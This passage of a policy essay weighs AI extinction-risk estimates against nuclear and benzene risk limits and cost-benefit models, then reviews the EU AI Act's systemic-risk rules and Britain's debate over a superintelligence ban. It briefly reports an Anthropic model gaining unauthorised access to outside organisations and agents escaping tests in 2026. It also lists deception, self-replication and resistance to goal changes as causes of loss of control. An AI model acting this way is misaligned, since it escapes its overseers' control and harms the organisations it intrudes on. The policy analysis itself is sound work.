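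The 10 percent estimate exceeds every limit, including the one for workers. The 5 percent estimate is half the limit for workers, who are paid for their work and can leave, but it is five times the British limit for the public, so an operator would have to reduce the risk almost regardless of cost. If the true risks are a hundred times lower, the first equals the public limit and the second falls below it, but both are still too high to be broadly acceptable. Developers would have to show that they had done everything reasonably practicable to reduce them. Under British standards, then, even someone who thinks Hinton's figure is a hundred times too high would have a reason to regulate.

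The Benzene opinion gives no period for its one in a thousand risk, but since it concerns regular exposure, a working life of 45 years is a natural choice. Over 45 years, the 5 percent estimate amounts to a 2.3 percent risk, 23 times the Benzene figure. The 10 percent estimate reaches 100 times that figure after ten years. Dividing both risks by 100 would reduce the first to about 1 in 4,400 over 45 years and the second to one in a thousand over ten years.

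The result also depends on whether the limit applies to each developer or to the whole industry. The British nuclear figures apply to one plant, whereas extinction estimates cover the whole AI industry. If ten developers contributed equally to the 5 percent estimate, each would be responsible for a risk of about 1 in 19,500 a year, roughly half the public limit. All ten could therefore meet the limit even though the industry as a whole exceeded it.

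The comparison so far counts extinction as eight billion individual deaths, but regulators often set separate, stricter limits for accidents that kill many people at once. In a survey that Koessler and colleagues cite, the acceptable yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion across countries and industries. Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, co-author of a leading AI textbook, applies this reasoning to extinction in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025). He starts from an acceptable nuclear meltdown risk of one in 10 million a year and concludes that the limit for extinction must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. He says today's AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous. That implies a current risk of about one in 1,000 a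 year, between the two estimates in the table.

### Cost-benefit analysis

A risk limit does not determine how much a government should spend on safety. US agencies decide this by comparing costs with benefits, and they price reductions in risk using the value of a statistical life. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. US agencies use about that value or a higher one. It measures what people pay to avoid small risks, not what any particular person's life is worth.

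In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Stanford University economist Charles Jones applies this method to extinction. He points out that Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to limit a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head.

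In his model, people divide their income between consumption c and spending on safety x over a period that lasts ten years in the baseline case. At the end, AI either kills everyone or the danger is over. People choose x to maximise

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) βV

Here u(c) is the benefit of consuming now, V is the value of the rest of their lives, and β is a discount for the delay. The probability of extinction is

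δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

Without any spending, the risk is δ₀. Spending can remove at most a share φ of it, and α determines how quickly the risk falls as spending rises. In the baseline case, Jones sets δ₀ at 1 percent and φ at one half, and assumes that spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk. He gives no weight to future generations.

Jones calculates that people should spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which would lower the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. When he changed one input at a time, the answer ranged from 5.9 percent of GDP, if spending can remove only a fifth of the risk, to 29.5 percent, if people also care about one future generation as large as the present one. He then ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen inputs and an initial risk between 0 and 2 percent. The average was 8.1 percent of GDP, but a third of the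 simulations gave zero. With an initial risk between 0 and 10 percent, the average rose to 20.7 percent. If the risk is 0.1 percent and the other inputs keep their original values, the best amount is zero.

These percentages seem too high by the paper's own standard. Spending 15.8 percent of income for ten years would cost each person 1.58 years of income, or about $88,000 using Jones's figure of $56,000 a year for average consumption. It would reduce each person's risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The likely cause is mismatched units, since the March 2025 version of the model measures spending against ten years' income but the value of life in single years of consumption. With consistent units, the baseline case justifies no spending, and spending is worthwhile only if the risk over the decade exceeds about 2.4 percent. A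 10 percent risk within ten years would justify spending 15.8 percent of GDP a year. A 5 percent risk over a century is about 0.5 percent per decade, which would justify no spending.

However, this holds only at the price of safety that Jones assumed, and nobody knows the real price. A cheap measure needs to reduce the risk only slightly to be worth its cost. Valued at $10 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3.4 quadrillion. A rule that cut a 5 percent risk by one hundredth, to 4.95 percent, would be worth $1.7 trillion. If the true risk were a hundred times lower, the same proportional cut would still be worth $17 billion, enough to pay for extensive safety testing. Cost-benefit analysis can therefore reject a vast safety programme while supporting a modest rule at the same level of risk.

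### Problems with the method

Aircraft engineers calculate the probability of a catastrophic failure from the measured failure rates of parts. Extinction estimates have no such data behind them, which is why Narayanan and Kapoor objected to using them in policy. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, objects that the hazard itself is undefined. He writes that risk analysts multiply the probability of a hazard by the exposure and vulnerability of whatever it threatens, but that "AI" is too vague a term to be the hazard.

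The Benzene opinion allows cautious assumptions but also requires substantial evidence, and a court might find that a survey of researchers' degrees of belief doesn't meet that standard. Rules that don't depend on a probability estimate would be easier to defend. For example, aviation rules prohibit designs in which a single fault could cause a catastrophe, and an AI regulator could similarly require that no single failed safeguard lead to loss of control.

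Very large losses create a different problem, because multiplying them by almost any probability gives a large number, especially for longtermists, who give great weight to people who might live in the distant future. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley argue that democratic governments cannot use the longtermist argument, since it would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today. They say that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports much more spending on preventing catastrophes. Counting only living people also limits the spending that tiny probabilities can justify. Removing a one-in-a-billion chance that all Americans die, for example, is worth only $3.4 million.

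Safety rules may also delay benefits, including medical ones. About 60 million people die each year. If a one-year delay to advanced AI meant losing treatments that would have prevented 1 percent of those deaths, the delay would have to lower the probability of extinction by about 0.0075 percentage points to save as many lives as the treatments would have. If AI could prevent half of all deaths, the figure would be almost 0.4 percentage points. Jones found in an earlier paper, *The AI Dilemma* (2024), that relatively large extinction risks can be worth taking if AI lowers mortality. An extension of that paper, published on a forum for effective altruists, adds the option of pausing to work on safety and the possibility of economic growth without advanced AI. Such growth weakens the case for accepting high risks, since people would give up less by waiting.

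Finally, a rule may not work, and it could even raise the risk, for instance if it slows careful developers and lets careless ones overtake them. Suppose a rule has a 60 percent chance of cutting a 5 percent risk by a tenth and a 40 percent chance of raising it by a tenth. The expected reduction is 0.1 percentage points, which is still worth a great deal. But if the two outcomes are equally likely, the expected reduction is zero, however high the extinction estimate is. Supporters of a rule therefore need evidence about its effects as well as about the danger, and the surveys of researchers provide evidence only about the danger.

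### Proposals for AI risk thresholds

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 AI companies promised to set thresholds above which severe risks would be intolerable. They could define these by what a model can do or by how much harm it is likely to cause. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, published the main proposal for the second approach that year. They define a risk threshold as a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. For example, a threshold might prohibit a model from raising the annual probability of a certain amount of cybercrime damage by more than a certain number of percentage points.

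They recommend that a company or regulator first decide how much risk is acceptable, then map the routes by which a model could cause harm, such as helping someone acquire a biological weapon. Finally, it would work out which capabilities push the risk over the limit, and require safeguards before a model with those capabilities goes into use. Decisions would then rest mainly on tests of capabilities, which are more reliable than estimates of risk. Training compute would be used only to identify models that need a closer look.

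Fixing the risk threshold in advance prevents a company from deciding after an alarming result that the risk was acceptable all along. But the company can still produce an estimate low enough to meet the threshold. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates, or that different assessors each judge one step towards the harm, with none of them deciding the total. They also warn against letting companies count only the risk they add to what competitors already cause, because each could then justify being reckless by saying the others will be too. They think regulators have more legitimacy than companies to set the limits, but that for now a risk threshold should inform decisions without settling them.

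Later proposals give governments a larger role. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes a system in which developers estimate the real-world harm from a model and regulators compare the estimate with limits set beforehand. NDTV reported that Russell has also urged governments to set acceptable levels of risk for each type of consequence. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that because society has never agreed on a tolerable level of risk from AI, its promoters have been able to substitute the logic of an arms race.

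Companies have done little to fill the gap. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that no developer stated its risk tolerance as a combination of probability and severity. Elon Musk's xAI came closest, with a threshold for misuse of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, but it gave no probability and set no tolerance for loss of control. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) adds that many developers measure only the additional risk from their models, using different baselines, which makes their results hard to compare.

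*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) reports that no major jurisdiction has publicly decided what failure rate is acceptable for high-risk AI, and calls for a public process to do so. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (September 2026) still described existing thresholds as largely qualitative or based on capabilities. Its example is "meaningful uplift", a common phrase for the help a model might give to someone making a biological weapon. The phrase identifies the right danger, but because it includes no number, two regulators could apply it to the same model and reach opposite conclusions.

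## The European Union's rules for general-purpose AI with systemic risk

On 13 September 2023, Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, read the Center for AI Safety's sentence about extinction to the European Parliament. In the *2023 State of the Union Address by President von der Leyen*, she attributed it to hundreds of leading AI developers, academics and experts. Her proposals were much milder than the warning. She wanted safeguards through the AI Act, an international panel of scientists modelled on the UN's climate panel, and access for start-ups to Europe's supercomputers. Mangin reported for the news service Agence Europe that she also urged negotiators, whose next session was due on 2 October, to adopt the Act as soon as possible.

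The final Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce large-scale risks. A code written under it lists loss of control as one of these risks, but neither text mentions extinction.

### How general-purpose models came into the Act

The Commission's original proposal, from April 2021, sorted AI by use. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring by governments, set strict rules for "high-risk" uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and left most others alone. A model that can write poems, software and legal letters has no single use, so the proposal hardly covered it. National governments added a clause on general-purpose systems to their version in December 2022, a week after OpenAI released ChatGPT, but left the details for later. The Parliament's version of June 2023 would have required developers of "foundation models" to identify and reduce foreseeable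 risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy.

Von der Leyen's speech came three months later, so it cannot be the reason the Act covers these models. At most, it helped the case for the stricter rules that negotiators discussed that autumn for the most powerful models.

In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy nearly stopped those rules. In a joint paper, they proposed "mandatory self-regulation", under which developers would follow codes of conduct and publish information about their models, with no sanctions at first. They argued that the danger lies in how people use a model, not in the model itself. They also wanted to protect European developers, including Mistral AI in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, two young companies that hoped to compete with OpenAI. The Parliament's negotiators replied that a small firm that builds a product on someone else's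 model can't inspect or repair that model, so the duty has to fall on the model's developer. They walked out of one meeting over the issue. The three governments' argument is especially weak for loss of control, because a model that escapes its developer's control can do harm without anyone using it dangerously.

The Parliament and the governments reached a deal on 9 December 2023, after three days of talks. All developers of general-purpose models would have to document them and respect copyright. Only developers of models with "systemic risk" would have safety duties, which they could meet by following a code of practice. The Parliament got binding rules with fines, and the governments got a threshold so high that the Commission could then name only OpenAI's GPT-4, and probably Google's Gemini, as above it. Algolia's *Article 52a*, a copy of the draft, shows that the negotiators added the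 rules late, as a new Title VIIIA in a text that already had its structure.

### What counts as systemic risk

Article 3 of the Act sets three conditions for systemic risk, in a definition that the law firm Pinsent Masons quotes in full. The risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole". It must also be able to spread at scale through products built on the model.

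Both human extinction and a wave of convincing disinformation would meet this definition. Unlike the US state laws on catastrophic risk, it sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage. This makes the definition flexible, but the Act does not specify whether a developer should spend its safety budget on the worst outcome or the most likely one.

Recital 110's examples of systemic risk include major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, cyberattacks, and help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The Act comes closest to the fears behind extinction estimates where the recital mentions "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" and models that copy themselves or train other models.

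Much of this wording in the recital comes from two international documents. The phrase about control comes from the Bletchley Declaration, which governments signed at a British summit in November 2023, and the passage on self-copying models comes from a code of conduct that the G7 countries had published two days earlier. Diplomats had therefore already softened the expert warning before it reached the Act. The recital's largest stated harm also comes from the G7 text. It is a chain reaction that could affect "up to an entire city", an entire field of activity or an entire community. Harm to a single city would fall far short of extinction, since even the Tokyo area, with some 37 million people, holds less than half a percent of humanity. Like any recital, this one imposes no duty.

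### The threshold of 10^25 FLOP

According to the European Commission, a model normally counts as general-purpose if it can generate language and its developer used more than 10^23 FLOP to train it. The Commission's *Article 51*, the official text as of July 2026, classifies a general-purpose model as having systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities. The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times the general-purpose threshold.

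A common approximation for the training compute of a language model is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable values in the network) and D is the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens, so its training took roughly 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, almost four times the threshold. If each chip averages 400 trillion operations a second, 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips reach 10^25 in about a month. At $2 per chip per hour, that costs some $14 million.

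A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer can contest the classification, but must show from the model's capabilities that it poses no systemic risk, as the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge (2025) explains. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its panel of scientists, if the model is as capable or influential as those above it. The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, which is faster than passing new legislation.

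### The duties and the fines

Article 55 requires the developer of a model with systemic risk to do four things:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it behave dangerously;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, including risks from the model's development as well as from its release and use;
- record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
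- protect the model and the computers it runs on against attack and theft.

None of these is a licensing requirement, though the Commission can intervene after a model is released. Article 55 requires providers to mitigate systemic risk but sets no limit on how much may remain, unlike the British rules for hazardous industries.

Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million limit matters only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum is €1.2 billion. The Commission can fine a company for a missing risk assessment or a refusal to hand over information, before any harm occurs. But a company that expects to earn trillions from superintelligence might pay the fine and continue developing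 it, so the power to take a model off the EU market is probably the stronger deterrent.

A separate bill, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped people harmed by AI to sue. Commissioner Jozef Síkela told the Parliament in October 2026 that the Commission had withdrawn it because national governments resisted it (Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*). He added that the AI Act and a revised law on defective products already cover part of the problem. Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, objects that a fine punishes the company without compensating the victim, who still has to prove fault and causation.

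### The Code of Practice

Article 55 is so general that a developer could hardly comply with it on its own. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, provides more detailed guidance. Independent experts wrote it after consulting about a thousand participants, and Yoshua Bengio was among the chairs for the safety part. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show the AI Office that it meets the same legal duties in another way.

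The Code's Safety and Security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. It names four risks that every signatory must examine:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm;
- loss of control;
- cyber offence;
- harmful manipulation.

When the Commission's enforcement powers began in August 2026, its own list of large-scale harms also included threats to fundamental rights, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Signatories must also look for further risks themselves. The Code describes loss of control much as safety researchers do, and its list of possible causes includes deception, self-replication, resistance to changes in a model's goals, and the autonomous improvement of AI systems. Under the Code, companies have to test for loss of control, which the Act itself mentions only in a recital.

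Each signatory writes a safety framework and sends it to the AI Office. For every risk, the framework must divide models into measurable tiers defined by what a model can do, including at least one tier that none of the signatory's models has reached. The signatory then states which tiers it considers acceptable, with which safeguards, and explains why.

A developer might, for example, define three risk tiers for biological weapons. A tier 1 model only repeats textbook material, a tier 2 model helps a biology graduate through some of the difficult steps, and a tier 3 model guides a novice through all of them. The developer might accept tier 2 with filters for dangerous requests and protection against model theft, but reject tier 3 whatever the safeguards. If it judges that tier 3 starts at a score of 50 percent on a laboratory test, it has to leave a safety margin, perhaps by acting at 40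 percent. Another developer could set the limit at 70 percent and still follow the Code if it could justify the choice.

A company that has signed the Code may continue to develop, release or use a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. On paper, this is the strictest commitment in the European rules, since it can require a company to stop developing a model before release. But the company decides what is acceptable, and the Code does not require it to express that as a probability.

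Signatories must normally also have independent outside experts evaluate a model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find anyone qualified. They must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious security breach (including a model copying itself out of the company's systems) within five, and a death within ten.

Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories, and Microsoft also signed. Meta refused in July 2025, when its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, complained of legal uncertainty and of measures that went far beyond the Act. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter and criticised the rest as harmful to innovation, which suggests that the industry did not dislike the safety duties most. No major Chinese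 developer was on the first list of signatories in August 2025.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for new models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year and until then relied on companies' voluntary cooperation. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, OpenAI offered the Commission access to a new model in the spring of 2026, while Anthropic declined an invitation to discuss the hacking abilities of its Mythos model with members of the European Parliament, reportedly because of the short notice. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order changes and impose fines. Companies have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply, according to the law firm blog WSGR Data Advisor (2026).

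The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions on Article 55 for developers of models with systemic risk. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, whose firm represents such developers in the EU, describes the Office's approach before August as very cooperative. Mätzler thinks the Office now expects companies to have their documents ready.

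The first difficult case concerns two incidents in summer 2026: the attack on Hugging Face, and another in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. According to the Chinese business outlet Yicai, Benifei complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told developers to get their models under control and said that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" them in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026) observes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had never before mentioned a recall in connection with specific incidents.

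By October, the Commission was investigating both companies, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Constantin (2026) writes in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that the companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, did not name the companies but said the first requests covered security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. One question was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. As of early December, the Commission does not appear to have fined anyone or restricted a model.

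The Office has few people for this work. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the powers took effect. Earlier in the year, Agence Europe reported that 40 of the Office's 140 employees worked on AI safety. A panel of 60 independent scientists, whose appointment the Commission announced in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026), can advise them. This may be enough people to read frameworks and question companies, but it is probably too few to repeat the developers' own tests on every leading model.

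### What the Digital Omnibus changed

In November 2025, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. The part on AI became law in the summer of 2026. According to Yicai, it postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as recruitment software, to December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products to August 2028. It also banned, from 2 December 2026, AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

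The package left Article 51 and its threshold unchanged, and the Commission's powers over general-purpose models began on the planned date. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against business lobbying, accuses the Commission of joining the technology industry to dismantle digital rules. The accusation is partly justified for the high-risk rules, but it hardly applies to the safety duties on the largest models.

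### Superintelligence in Brussels and Strasbourg

In her 2026 State of the Union speech, three years after she quoted the extinction warning, von der Leyen called on Europe to "pace the frontier", a phrase she borrowed from Dario Amodei of Anthropic. She warned of hacking on an unprecedented scale and of models that improve themselves. If the heads of the leading companies say it is time to slow such models down, she argued, politicians should be equally clear. In 2023, the European Commission had a bill before the Parliament. In 2026, the only new measure on this point in the Commission's own summary of the speech, *State of the Union 2026* (2026), is a meeting with the main developers to discuss how Europe can support the industry's efforts.

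Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from AI, welcomed von der Leyen's directness but felt that clear red lines were missing. Soares and Jahangir (2026) report in *What Von der Leyen’s State of the Union Means for Europe’s Tech* that Uuk also wanted to know what Europe would do about a system that nobody could show to be under meaningful human control. Under the AI Act, the Commission could keep such a system off the European market, but it could not stop a company from building or running it in California.

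Some members of the European Parliament want an international agreement for this reason. In a debate on 22 October 2026, Sergey Lagodinsky of Germany called for a "strategic AI restraint treaty" that would include the United States and China. Axel Voss, a German conservative, proposed inspections modelled on those of the International Atomic Energy Agency, along with mandatory testing before release, incident reports and liability. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right, countered that Europe could shape global rules only if it also led in developing AI, and said supporters of more regulation were living on a "different planet".

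On 12 November, the Parliament voted 405 to 133, with 60 abstentions, for a resolution calling for an international agreement modelled on nuclear non-proliferation. The agreement would cover technologies that affect global security, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance* (2026). Most of the resolution concerns AI in elections and public administration, and it has no legal force. The Commission does not appear to have proposed a law to ban or license superintelligence.

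### Training compute as a trigger

Compute has practical advantages as a trigger. A developer knows roughly how much compute a model will use before training starts, but can test its capabilities only afterwards. Regulators can check the figure against the number of chips and the time they ran. Large training runs are also expensive, so universities and small firms fall below the threshold.

But compute measures the resources used to train a model, while the danger depends on what the model can do. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in 2024 that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a capability that took 10^25 FLOP in December 2023 would take about one twenty-third of that compute in December 2026, so a model with it would fall well below the threshold. For example, DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024,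 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the threshold. DeepSeek built its R1 model on V3, and in January 2025 R1 came close to OpenAI's best publicly available reasoning model on several tests.

Training compute also leaves out the computing a model does when it answers. A model that reasons for an hour can solve problems it could not solve in a second, and a thousand copies working together may achieve more than one. The threshold also captures a growing number of ordinary models as chips become cheaper. The Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) still attributed the models with systemic risk to a handful of companies, but Epoch AI counted more than 30 models above 10^25 FLOP by mid-2025.

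The Act's defenders can point out that the threshold creates only a presumption, which a developer can rebut, and that the Commission can also designate models below the threshold. Koessler and colleagues recommended a similar approach, using compute to select models for closer examination. The defence works only if the Commission uses this power to designate capable models and revises the threshold when it goes out of date. In July 2026, Article 51 still used the original figure of 10^25.

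The Act has no higher class for models far above the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. A model just above it and one trained with a thousand times as much compute have the same legal duties, and any extra caution has to come from the developer's own risk tiers. For extinction risk, this is probably a bigger problem than the threshold failing to catch a model, since the first superintelligence is likely to need far more than 10^25 FLOP.

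### Other criticisms

Leaving those tiers to the developers lets each company judge its own models, and competition gives all of them a reason to be lenient. Supporters of the Code can reply that nobody else knows the models as well, and that detailed limits written into law in 2024 would already be obsolete. Companies must also justify their tiers to the AI Office, which can compare frameworks and challenge the weakest. Alexandra Geese, a German Green, told the Parliament that technology "cannot be governed by a blog post", and the Code does at least turn promises that companies used to make on their blogs into documents that a regulator can demand. But it will amount to more than self-regulation only if the AI Office rejects frameworks it finds inadequate, and no such rejection has become public.

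European companies complain mainly about cost. In July 2025, more than 40 of them, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral AI, asked for a two-year pause in the Act. A fixed cost weighs more on a small developer. Safety work costing €2 million for one model would take 0.01 percent of a €20 billion turnover but 4 percent of a €50 million turnover. But the Code allows smaller companies simpler ways to comply, and most developers above the threshold are American or Chinese, so the systemic-risk rules burden Europe's competitors more than Europe. The Commission's ambitions have also changed. Von der Leyen said in September 2026 that Europe does not need to develop the most advanced technology to get the most value from it, which weakens the argument for sparing European developers to help them catch up.

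The Act's most serious gap for loss of control is its treatment of unreleased models. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes that the Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Lawyers cited by Constantin argue that the Act therefore does not cover testing, including the tests from which the agents escaped in the summer of 2026. Yet a dangerous system could escape while its developer is still testing it, or while the company is using it privately to build the next one.

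The Commission can answer with other parts of the Act. Article 55 covers risks from a model's development, and recital 110 refers to the model's entire lifecycle, which begins with the main training run under the Commission's 2025 guidelines. On this reading, a developer that intends to sell a model in Europe has duties long before it does so. The argument is plausible for a model the developer plans to sell, but much weaker for one it never intends to sell. If a developer in the United States kept a superintelligence for its own use, the Act might not apply to it at all.

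## The United Kingdom from the Bletchley summit to a proposed superintelligence ban

British ministers took up the extinction warning early, but the UK Parliament has passed no law on frontier models. On 26 October 2023, six weeks after von der Leyen's speech, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak quoted the same Center for AI Safety sentence at the Royal Society in London. He said that in the most unlikely but extreme cases, humanity could lose control of AI completely. He added that people did not need to lose sleep over this yet, and that some experts thought it would never happen.

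Von der Leyen had used the sentence to argue for a law. Sunak said Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate", because nobody can write sensible laws about something they don't yet understand. He said the government first had to learn what the models could do and could not rely on companies to assess themselves, so he announced a public institute to test the models.

### The Bletchley Declaration and the institute

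A week later, Sunak hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The Bletchley Declaration, signed by 28 countries and the EU, warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most advanced models. It expressed particular concern about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation. It did not mention extinction, and its closest reference was the phrase about control later copied into the AI Act.

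The declaration did not define "catastrophic", so governments could sign it with different risks in mind, from a failed power grid to the end of humanity. This probably made it easier for the United States and China to sign the same text. The declaration created no duties for companies, and governments promised only to study the risks together and develop policies suited to their own circumstances. The summit's most durable result was a review of the research, which became the International AI Safety Report.

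The AI Safety Institute, which grew out of a government taskforce, opened in November 2023 to test advanced models and study their risks. Sunak wanted someone other than the companies to assess their models, but the institute had no power to demand a model or block its release. Leading companies had agreed at Bletchley to let governments test their models before release. Politico reported the following April that several had not yet done so, although the institute did test new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release later in 2024.

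In February 2025, the Labour government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and narrowed its work to serious threats such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, leaving out bias and freedom of speech. The institute continued its research on loss of control, and the renaming gave it no new legal powers.

### Labour's promised AI bill

Labour won the July 2024 election with a manifesto that promised "binding regulation" of the few companies developing the most powerful models. Two weeks later, the King's Speech, which sets out the government's planned legislation, said ministers would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation", but it did not list an AI bill. The Guardian reported in 2025 that ministers had delayed the bill, first to stay in line with the Trump administration and later to prepare a wider one that also covered copyright.

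In LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), Labour MP Alex Sobel blamed "competing priorities" and urged his party to keep its promise by making the pursuit of superintelligence illegal. By July 2026, the government had a different kind of bill in mind. When peers asked about AI legislation, a minister pointed to the institute and a "regulation for growth" bill, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) in Hansard, Parliament's official record.

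In February 2026, Lord Leong told the House of Lords that some experts expected AI to exceed human capabilities by 2030, with significant effects on the economy and national security (Hansard, 2026). He cited the institute as the government's means of assessing serious risks. More than two years after Sunak's speech, ministers were still answering questions about superintelligence by referring to the institute, which can only advise.

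### The campaign in Parliament

Much of the pressure for a law came from ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence. By December 2025, more than 100 lawmakers supported its call for binding rules on the most powerful AI, California Insider reported. They included a former AI minister, Viscount Camrose, and a former defence secretary, Lord Browne. The total included members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures, so it overstates the campaign's support in Westminster.

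The campaign also reached the House of Lords. In January 2026, Lord Fairfax opened a debate by citing a warning from the head of MI5, the domestic intelligence service, about autonomous AI systems that might evade human control, as Hansard records. Three weeks later, Lord Hunt asked whether the government would propose an international moratorium on superintelligence and thanked ControlAI for its support, according to Hansard. Peers questioned ministers in both debates, but neither debate could change the law.

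Sobel then proposed an amendment for an AI "kill switch". It defined superintelligence as AI that can compromise national security by itself, escape oversight and upset international stability, according to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*. On 8 September 2026, he introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short speech for a new law. Members of the US Congress were pursuing a similar ban at the time, as Perrigo (2026) reports in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*.

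Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support the bill and seek an international agreement. They included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The government said the bill was not the right approach, but it was "exploring" narrower measures against national security risks (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*).

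The Commons scheduled the bill's second reading, the first debate on its principles, for Friday 13 November, but does not appear to have held it. Five days later, *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) described a forthcoming debate led by a Plaid Cymru MP as the first of its kind in the Commons. In early December, there was still no sign that Sobel's bill had advanced.

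### What the superintelligence bill would prohibit

ControlAI wrote the bill with help from Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, according to its *UK ASI Draft Bill*. The published draft, ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, defines superintelligence as any AI system that can seriously damage Britain's security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, government, intelligence services or police. This definition does not depend on intelligence, so it would exclude a system that outperformed every scientist but could not defeat the state, though it might include a less versatile system with exceptional hacking skills.

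The draft never mentions extinction, although the campaign around it does. BriefTea's *UK lawmakers urge Andy Burnham to ban superintelligent AI* links the lawmakers' letter to Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 percent. The draft turns the fear of extinction into a concern about national security and loss of control, which is sensible because an AI system that meant to kill everyone would first have to overcome the authorities that could stop it.

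No court can test whether a system meets the definition until the system exists, by which time a ban may be useless. The draft therefore regulates three kinds of "precursor":

- resources, starting with computing power, whose main suppliers would have to record their customers and report suspicious use;
- skills, namely hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing dangerous technology, each without meaningful human direction;
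- "accelerants", starting with AI systems that carry out AI research with substantial autonomy.

Anyone who deliberately tried to improve one of these skills could be guilty of facilitating superintelligence. For example, a London security company might train an AI agent to break into networks by itself so that clients can fix weaknesses before criminals find them. A beneficial purpose would be no defence, so the company's directors could in principle face life imprisonment. The ban would therefore affect ordinary commercial work long before anyone came close to building superintelligence.

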